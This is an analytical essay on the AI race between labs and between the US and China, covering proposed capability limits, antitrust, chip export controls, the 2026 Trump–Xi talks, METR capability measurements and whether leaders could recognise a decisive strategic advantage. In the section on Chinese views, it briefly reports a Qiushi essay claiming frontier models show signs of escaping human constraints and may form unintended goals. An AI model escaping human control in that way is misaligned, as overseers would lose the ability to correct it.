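On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer could pass each limit only after showing it had adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

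Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's results on this measure and offered to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. He also thought using it would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning. Such a limit is only useful if it binds everyone about equally, and each company has a reason to prefer a measure that makes its own models look further from the limit.

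David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The objection is that established companies support rules they can afford in order to keep out competitors that can't. This worry is reasonable because, as Karpf observes, Anthropic was winning when Amodei proposed to slow the race.

But Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also supported the September call, and they can't all have been protecting first place. Each might still gain from less competition, since a slower race would let all of them spend less on chips and earn more from the models they already have. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, both firms can prefer a slower pace even though neither wants to slow down alone. A company could support the same agreement for profit or for safety, so its support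 reveals little about which it cares about more.

Under a private agreement, companies could use safety as an excuse to offer customers worse products at higher prices. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

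Most of the experts consulted for *AI & Antitrust*, which the US Chamber of Commerce published in November, opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for sharing safety research, but it would do less for an agreement to delay new models. That kind of agreement would relieve the pressure to race, but it also most resembles a cartel. If companies can't lawfully make one, each must either slow down alone or wait for the government to make everyone slow down.

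### Whether the lead caused the caution

A leading company usually has the most capable model, so it is difficult to separate the effect of being ahead from the effect of having a dangerous model. Astra's capabilities triggered OpenAI's strictest safeguards. If three rivals had released equally capable models the week before, OpenAI would have had the same technical reasons for care but a stronger commercial reason to hurry. No one has observed that situation, so it is unknown how much OpenAI's position mattered.

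Companies also differ in ways that have little to do with their rank. Anthropic's leaders were worried about catastrophic risks when the company was behind, and they may be cautious now for the same reasons. Comparing one company at different times avoids part of this problem. For Anthropic and OpenAI, this comparison mostly counts against the idea that success brings caution, since both made their most generous promises when they were smaller and further from AGI. But competition has also become fiercer since then, and that may have mattered more than either company's rank.

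Better evidence would come from a developer that was clearly ahead, knew it, and delayed its next model for months at a loss while its competitors remained free to continue. Anthropic has promised something close to this, but only if its models reach a certain level of capability while it has a large enough lead, and it may never meet both conditions at once. If it does, Anthropic itself will decide whether its lead is still significant, and its investors and customers could argue that it isn't.

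## How governments act on a perceived lead

President Trump has treated the American lead over China in AI as a reason not to slow down. On 26 September 2026, after three days of talks in Washington with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he put the lead at one to two years, although published estimates put it at months. He added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Anthropic, by contrast, has promised to slow down if it gains a clear lead in highly capable AI.

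If officials believed that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the world, they would deny their rival whatever it most needed, even if that meant losing valuable exports, and guard their own best models closely. Officials who expected ordinary economic competition would want to sell chips and models to as many countries as possible. Both governments have done some of each.

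### What American officials say about winning

Two years after a congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI, private companies were still paying for most of the American effort. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*.

Trump began his second term by rescinding Joe Biden's order requiring basic safety reporting from AI companies. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", which called for removing barriers to innovation (Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). Trump has since declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In June 2026 his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the biggest risk from AI was China getting ahead (Quaggin, 2026, *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*).

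These officials rarely say what the winner would get. Graylin argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that American strategy assumes the first country to reach AGI will gain a permanent strategic advantage. But some official statements sound more like hopes for a successful export industry. According to *The Real AI Race* in Foreign Affairs, Vice President JD Vance said in Paris in February 2025 that American AI would remain "the gold standard worldwide".

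The US government's staffing decisions didn't suggest a race for world domination either. In early 2025 Trump's cost-cutting office, the Department of Government Efficiency, targeted all probationary federal employees for dismissal. According to Rendall and colleagues, this meant dismissing most of the federal employees who worked on AI.

### How the race narrative spread

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, examines where this language came from, and a co-author summarised its findings in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. American fears of losing to China date from 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Technology companies soon began to cite China when they wanted something from Washington. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting American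 work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

Military suppliers made a similar case. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The Pentagon's request for AI funding grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

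A national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called in 2021 for more military spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Some of the people around it later helped write government policy. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the idea that the first country to reach AGI would gain a "decisive strategic advantage" became popular in Washington policy circles. Biden's senior officials told reporters privately that they had calculated every move to keep China from reaching AGI first. Private remarks like these are better evidence of what officials believe than speeches are, although these officials knew reporters would use them.

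AI companies still cite foreign competition when they lobby the government. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes their submissions to the White House for the Action Plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Anthropic and Google also wrote of competition with China or other countries.

Ó hÉigeartaigh has concluded elsewhere that American actors constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues similarly argue that the real race to AGI is mainly between companies based in the United States.

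The history shows that companies gained from the narrative, but not that officials would have thought differently without it or that the companies were insincere. The Transformer article acknowledges that some advocates believed what they said. It also discloses that Transformer's main funder has supported two of the research organisations that it says shaped Biden's policy. The account is awkward for that funder, which makes it a little more credible.

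Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, argues that the rivalry is real. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that the Chinese Communist Party wants complete dominance of the most important technologies. He cited an April 2025 Politburo meeting at which Xi admitted that China lacked key technologies and told officials to "firmly seize the initiative in AI". Chhabra is not a neutral witness, since he worked on technology policy in Biden's White House and his company competes with Chinese developers. But Xi's words are on the record, and independent writers also treat the race as real. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), for example, describes two "barely controlled" races, one between a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers.

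The two sides disagree less than it appears. Chhabra's evidence shows that China wants to lead in AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh doubts the narrower claim that China is racing to superintelligence to gain lasting geopolitical dominance. Xi's instruction would make sense for any government that wanted strong industries and a modern army.

### Withholding chips and selling them

The United States began restricting Chinese technology companies in Trump's first term, when it put Huawei on a trade blacklist. In October 2022 the Biden administration went much further by restricting China's access to the chips used to train frontier AI. It added more restrictions in 2023 and 2024, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). The Chinese company DeepSeek adapted by building its V3 and R1 models with the H800, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules.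 IT Brief UK reports that DeepSeek's chief executive has said the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips, never money.

The US export controls on advanced chips are the best evidence that American officials have acted on a belief in decisive advantage. Transformer attributes the controls partly to the belief that whoever reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. But it also says this idea became popular after ChatGPT appeared, which was a month after the October 2022 controls. Advanced chips are also useful for ordinary weapons and intelligence work, so a government that expected only conventional military competition might have restricted them too.

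Trump's second administration has been less consistent. It announced plans to roll back Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to most of the world, and to introduce new controls aimed at China. In May 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said selling advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates was necessary "to win the AI race". According to Phenomenal World (2025), the administration's new priority is to export American chips, data storage and models around the world.

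Officials have used the same slogan to justify both withholding chips and selling them. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* explains how each policy could make sense. A country preparing for a war fought with AI would guard its best systems even from friendly countries, in case they leaked to the enemy. A country that wanted economic supremacy would treat AI more like oil and try to control the market.

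Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, told The New York Times that Trump's December 2025 decision to allow H200 sales to China was "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* replied that the critics' fears depended on superintelligence arriving soon, and that AI progress seemed to have plateaued. The second claim has held up poorly, given how much of its research Anthropic has since automated, but the first still helps interpret Trump's decision.

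Chhabra had called access to chips the most important factor under American control that could let China close the gap. He estimated that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that manufacturers made perhaps a hundred times as many of them. A president who expected a few months' lead to decide who ruled the world would have had little reason to sell China any of these chips. Trump may have thought the American lead was large enough to survive the sales, but they were still less cautious than one would expect if he saw AI as a decisive weapon.

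The United States has since tightened the policy again, adding restrictions on advanced AI chips shortly before Trump met Xi in November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). These reversals look more like bargaining over trade and security than a settled plan to reach AGI first. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

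Like Amodei's proposed coalition, chip controls fall somewhere between restraint and coercion. China used its own economic leverage in 2025, when it restricted rare earth exports in response to American tariffs. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns of a "snowball effect" in which harsher American measures lead a cornered China to look for more leverage, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

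### Whether China is racing to AGI

Official Chinese policy puts more emphasis on using AI than on building the most powerful system. Brookings points to the government's "AI Plus" programme, which promotes AI in research, manufacturing, education and health care, and to the latest five-year plan, which favours robots and other machines that use AI.

Chinese spending also appears to be much lower. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bank of China announcement of a 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) investment programme. That is less than a quarter of what the four American companies announced for 2026 alone, though one bank's programme is only part of China's total.

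A shortage of money and chips could explain much of this, whatever China's leaders believe about AGI. The H200 decision provides a better test because it gave China a chance to buy more computing power. Beijing responded by limiting imports of the chip to protect its own chipmakers. That choice makes more sense for a government preparing for a long competition in which it can't rely on American suppliers than for one that thinks AGI is a few years away and the winner will take everything.

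Chinese companies also let anyone download many of their best models. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* reports that Xi strongly endorsed this approach at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. A government that hoped to dominate others with its AI would be unlikely to share it. But free models are a good way for a country that is behind to win foreign users and take business from the leader, and China could stop releasing them if it got ahead.

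The evidence on the other side comes mostly from companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, both talk about AGI. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) notes that Alibaba's public embrace of AGI and superintelligence challenges the view that China cares only about practical applications. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and thinks Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. This matters because the case for a decisive advantage depends mostly on superintelligence, meaning AI that goes far beyond human ability. Amadori and colleagues also cite a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, which suggests it sees their knowledge as a security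 matter.

Official Chinese warnings about AI have become stronger. In February 2026 China Daily's *Superintelligence development* excerpted an interview in which the researcher Zeng Yi said that safety should be the top priority. On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a longer warning by Qing Yuan, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"). Qing wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals people did not intend and even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

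Qing's essay doesn't ask anyone to slow down, so it is unlikely to be a laggard's attempt to hold back the leader by exaggerating such dangers. Qing criticises unnamed countries for imposing export controls and says that distrust has made it hard to cooperate on military AI. Qing recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as public health and disaster relief, and giving industry room to experiment. Nothing in the essay suggests that China's leaders expect AI to give them control of the world, though an essay in a party journal is weaker evidence than a change in spending or regulation.

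Some Chinese researchers fear American control. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek wrote that he had no choice but to join a "cruel arms race", since other companies would build the same models if he stopped. In a post quoted in ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, he compared Anthropic controlling AGI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. ChinaTalk thinks he was partly responding to Amodei's harsh remarks about China's political system. Liu speaks only for himself, but responses on Chinese technology forums were mostly supportive. His views may be an example of how the enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model appears among AI researchers.

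### The talks of September and November 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. Before the September meeting, China objected to restrictions on semiconductors, and the United States objected to distillation and open-source models, according to The Jakarta Post's *Donald Trump and Xi Jinping should align on AI* (2026). The two leaders' announcement was more modest.

| What they agreed | How it became public | What remained unclear |
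|---|---|---|
| A channel for AI incidents (September) | Both governments' statements | When it would open, which incidents it would cover and what each side would share |
| A dialogue on risks and benefits (September) | White House statement | What it might lead to, beyond a meeting by November |
| "Joint guardrails" (November) | Trump's remarks to reporters | What the guardrails would be |
| Human involvement in military decisions (November) | Bessent's television interview | How either side would apply it or check the other |

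The United States, which is ahead in AI, seems to have pushed for the US-China communication channel for AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek account of the White House announcement, reports that Bessent focused on the channel in preparatory meetings with Chinese officials. Trump said that China, which is behind, had a different goal: "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot". China's published complaints were about access to chips, so his description may be unfair.

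One position makes sense for a leader and the other for a laggard. A hotline reduces the risk of an accidental conflict without reducing the American lead, whereas sharing technology or slowing down would reduce it. Trump rejected both, which for now also rules out the kind of technology-sharing deal that Stafford and Trager modelled. Anthropic expects talks to go best when the United States is far ahead. Trump thought it was far ahead, and the talks produced a way to communicate but no limits on anyone's AI.

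The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They talked about superintelligence without settling what it meant. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he added that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a vaguer version from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which Xi said that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, according to jacquesthibs. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

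Even a detailed agreement would do little to limit a decisive advantage. A country with overwhelming AI could have a general approve every attack and still defeat everyone else. The agreement would mainly help in a crisis between more equal powers, where it would make two automated systems less likely to escalate a conflict before anyone could stop them.

### Caution about the models themselves

Trump's government has been more cautious than his language suggests. When the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, he denied that AI needed guardrails and said a "strong and smart" president was enough, according to Finkel's *Can Trump and Xi cooperate to guide humanity through the AI revolution?* By then, his administration had spent months deciding which American models could go on sale.

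The change began with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Sheehan describes a confused American response from April to July. The policy analyst Dean Ball called the result a "de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime for frontier models", and at one point Trump took another Anthropic model, Claude Fable, offline. A government that believed any delay might let a rival dominate the world would have found it much harder to restrict its own country's models. But the administration seems to have acted because it feared what the models could do, not because its lead gave it time to spare.

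China slowed its own companies in 2023, when it was further behind. Sheehan recalls that they held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote rules for generative AI. Regulators were mostly worried about political content, so this is better evidence that China will accept delays to protect its political system than that it will accept them to prevent a loss of control over AI.

A Zhipu co-founder has predicted that China will have a model as capable as Mythos by the end of 2026, and the American think tank IAPS expects one by February 2027. Once a Chinese company has such a model, Washington will have to decide whether to keep holding back American models, and Beijing will have to decide whether to let its companies give theirs away.

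## Whether leaders would recognise a decisive advantage

Trump's estimate of the American lead in AI was much higher than published estimates. A government that can misjudge an ordinary lead this badly might have a decisive advantage without knowing it, or believe it has one when it doesn't.

To recognise a decisive advantage, a leader has to know what its own AI can do, what its rivals' AI can do, whether the difference would let it overpower those rivals, and how long the advantage will last. A mistake about any of these can make the conclusion wrong. If the mistakes are independent, a leader needs to be about 97% sure of each of the four judgements to be 90% sure of the conclusion.

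### What the leader's own AI can do

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of tasks the model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, and that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

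A test can't rank models that pass nearly all of it. METR's original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, and METR (2026) reported in February that models could do nearly all of its expanded set too. It estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could handle tasks that take people about 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains why METR could not give a useful upper limit.

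Even specialists have trouble interpreting these numbers. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, after the Opus 4.6 result, she called such forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, so she may have been right the first time, although METR changed its tasks in the meantime and the figures are not strictly comparable.

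A developer may know fairly well how fast its AI is improving but much less well how capable it is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anything from 12 to 62 hours.

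Performance on tests can also differ from performance at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. METR's tests give a similar success rate for tasks roughly ten times as long. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes from data like these that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in practice. The gap depends on the type of work, though. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for running finished models.

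Models seem weakest at tasks where success is hard to check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A campaign against a nuclear power would take a great deal of judgement and allow no practice runs, so a government that relied on coding scores could overestimate how much its AI would help plan one.

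A developer can also overlook an ability that its model already has. OpenAI tracks the logarithm of its models' perplexity, where lower is better. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the company had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for over a year, and that answers began to arrive one after another once it upgraded to a model that scored about 0.76. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said that nobody could easily have predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

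OpenAI noticed the mathematical ability quickly because it was already looking for it. Testing also revealed the cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December. A company has less reason to test whether its model could find submarines, and it lacks the military data to do so. Developers may therefore be slowest to discover the abilities that matter most for a decisive advantage.

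### What rivals' AI can do

Outsiders can test a rival's released models, but the most capable ones may be those that a company is still keeping to itself.

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the assessment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that this acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. The public models alone are also consistent with a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise the old pace of progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training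 between July and October.

A foreign intelligence service that followed only public releases could have missed the change. Well-informed Americans missed it too. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Chips and data centres are easier to observe than models. Satellites can photograph construction, and analysts can estimate how much electricity a site uses and how many chips a country has bought. Bauschard cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, though the count depends on the definition of a data centre. Such figures help analysts estimate an upper limit on how much AI a country can train and run, but are much less useful for judging how well it uses its hardware.

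METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from expanding its training hardware faster than before, so a rival that had counted Anthropic's chips perfectly would still have missed it. Even secret technical data could mislead a spy. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's perplexity score hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The models improved greatly in that time, but through later stages of training that perplexity doesn't measure.

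Companies have good commercial reasons to keep this information secret. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative so that other developers could not use it to speed up their own work. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing a roadmap for faster progress would increase the danger. That is a fair argument, particularly since Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that close competitors may take more risks once they can see each other's progress. But a foreign government that knows Anthropic has withheld this evidence may assume the situation is worse than it is.

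Espionage could fill some of these gaps for the thief while making the victim's assessment less accurate. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that cyberattacks had already compromised it. Similarly, if spies had copied a leader's newest model, the leader might believe it was a year ahead of a rival that already had the same technology, much as the United States misjudged how close the Soviet Union was to a bomb.

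### Whether the difference amounts to power

Bauschard objects that "lead in AI" is too vague to be useful. One country might have the better model for cyberattacks while another has more robots in its factories or more AI in its armed forces. A lead matters strategically if it changes what one side can do to the other. If China could disable American weapons through cyberattacks that the United States could neither detect nor recover from, it would have a serious advantage regardless of which country led on benchmarks.

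Mitre (2025), who directs RAND's work on global and emerging risks, gave a Senate subcommittee an example of how such an advantage might appear. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre asked what the government would do if a company announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of people. The model might find flaws in an enemy's defences so well that it made a "splendid first cyber strike" possible. Mitre called this kind of sudden, decisive capability a "wonder weapon".

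In Mitre's example, no single organisation would know whether it had a wonder weapon. The company would know that its model was excellent at finding flaws in software. The armed forces would know which enemy systems they needed to disable, but not whether the model could break into them. Testing the model on those systems might alert the enemy, who would then repair the flaws. Mitre recommends that national security agencies experiment with advanced AI to look for possible wonder weapons, which would at least combine what the company and the armed forces know.

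AI might instead change the military balance gradually. Mitre's examples of such changes include whether forces can still hide from sensors and whether a few precise weapons can defeat many cheap ones. These changes would depend on how widely each side had adopted AI, and there might be no day on which anyone could say the balance had become decisive.

In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd describe the threshold for AGI as "unknown, potentially unknowable". The threshold for a decisive advantage should be even harder to identify, because it also depends on the rival's weapons, defences and willingness to fight. Leaders may therefore recognise it only in hindsight.

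A leader close to the threshold could plausibly fail to recognise that it had a decisive advantage. A leader far beyond the threshold could recognise its advantage without knowing exactly where the threshold was. Even hindsight is reliable only if somebody puts the advantage to the test. The United States never put its nuclear monopoly to the test, and 77 years later people can still argue about whether it was decisive.

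### How long the difference will last

How long a lead lasts depends on how fast both sides will progress, and METR could not precisely estimate even Anthropic's current speed. METR's best estimate was twice the earlier pace, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that pace.

Suppose a leader is ahead by six months of progress at the old pace, and its rival now moves at twice that pace. If the leader also moves at twice the old pace, its lead stays the same. If it moves at 1.3 times the old pace, the rival catches up in under nine months. If it moves at three times the old pace, its lead triples in a year. All three speeds are consistent with METR's evidence about a company that gave METR unusually good access, and the leader would know less about its rival than METR knew about that company.

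METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times as it learned more, so it had little confidence in this conclusion.

Asking the people who do the work may not help leaders much in judging their advantage. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. Measured progress had only doubled. Both figures could be right, since some parts of research can't go faster however productive people feel, but an executive who relied on the employees' impressions could greatly overestimate how fast the company's lead would grow.

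### From the laboratory to the head of government

A few employees running tests on an unreleased model would probably know first. They would have to persuade the company's executives that the results were real and important, and the executives would have to decide whom to tell. OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government promptly about their cryptographic discoveries, but a company might wait if it feared the government would take over its project.

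State laws, agreements with the White House and debates in Congress are still shaping the rules for independent auditing. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that, for now, companies decide how much access evaluators such as METR get. Anthropic plans to give six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. For the November assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR could say that information had been removed and whether METR's findings depended on it, but not what it was.

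OpenAI wants the law to require companies to report publicly on how much AI is speeding up their research. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. Officials would learn more about the pace of progress from either step, but they might still not learn that a model had become decisive against a particular country, which the company itself might not know.

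Companies can also be slow to interpret their own results. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. For example, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published this in November, almost four months later. If the American lead is only two or three months, a warning that takes four months could arrive after the lead has gone.

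This uncertainty also affects Anthropic's promise to slow down if it leads, which can depend on whether AI progress has doubled in speed. METR estimated from test scores that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already passed the doubling threshold, but METR's estimate alone doesn't show whether it has.

Officials who did receive a warning might not believe it. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. Officials would also have reason to distrust whoever warned them. METR's assessment, for example, appeared two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

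Experts would give conflicting advice. Mother Jones quotes Kokotajlo as saying in November that an intelligence explosion will probably happen in 2027, while Naam argues that such forecasts are becoming less realistic every month. A president who can't see the evidence may believe whichever expert supports the existing policy.

Official assessments can be out of date as well. The International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries support, first appeared in January 2025. By October it had to be updated, and Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a yearly report could not keep up. Mitre advises the government to prepare plans for surprises such as a Chinese breakthrough or a loss of control. This would save time once a warning came, although officials would still have to decide whether to act on it.

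### Missing a real advantage, or acting on an imagined one

A leader that fails to recognise a decisive advantage will keep hurrying. It has time for months of safety work, but it skimps on testing because it thinks its rivals are close. Those rivals are safer from coercion in the meantime, since the leader won't threaten to use a power it doesn't know it has. They are in danger if the leader discovers its advantage late, because it may then think it has only a few weeks to act, with no time to consult anyone or consider what the world should look like afterwards.

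The rival might also recognise the advantage first, perhaps because its spies have better information than the leader's president. It would then have a reason to attack before the leader recognised the advantage. The leader would have offered no reassurance and taken no special precautions, because it did not know it had an advantage.

If a leader wrongly believes it has a decisive advantage, the consequences depend on how it acts. If it slows down to work on safety, a rival may overtake it. That could be very serious near the end of the race, but earlier on the leader can speed up again when it notices its mistake. If it instead issues an ultimatum, it may end up at war with a nuclear power that it can't disarm.

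This difference gives an uncertain leader a reason to choose caution over coercion. Suppose that successful coercion gains the leader 10 and a failed attempt loses it 100. Coercion is worthwhile only if the leader is more than 91% sure that its advantage is decisive. If a pause for safety gains it 10 when the advantage is decisive and loses it 10 when it isn't, the pause is worthwhile if the leader is more than 50% sure. A leader that was 90% sure of each of the four parts would be about 66% sure of the whole, which is enough to justify the pause but not coercion.

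These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the leader knows how uncertain it is and doesn't expect to lose everything by waiting. An overconfident president could reach 91% on poor evidence.

A frightened rival may react to an imagined advantage much as it would to a real one. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics warning that China might move against Taiwan, or try to disrupt American AI, if it believed American companies were close to AGI. A rival with weaker suspicions is more likely to speed up its own work, as the United States did during the missile gap, than to attack.

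The leader would find it hard to correct the rival's mistake. It could deny having a decisive advantage, but a government that had one and feared an attack would also deny it.
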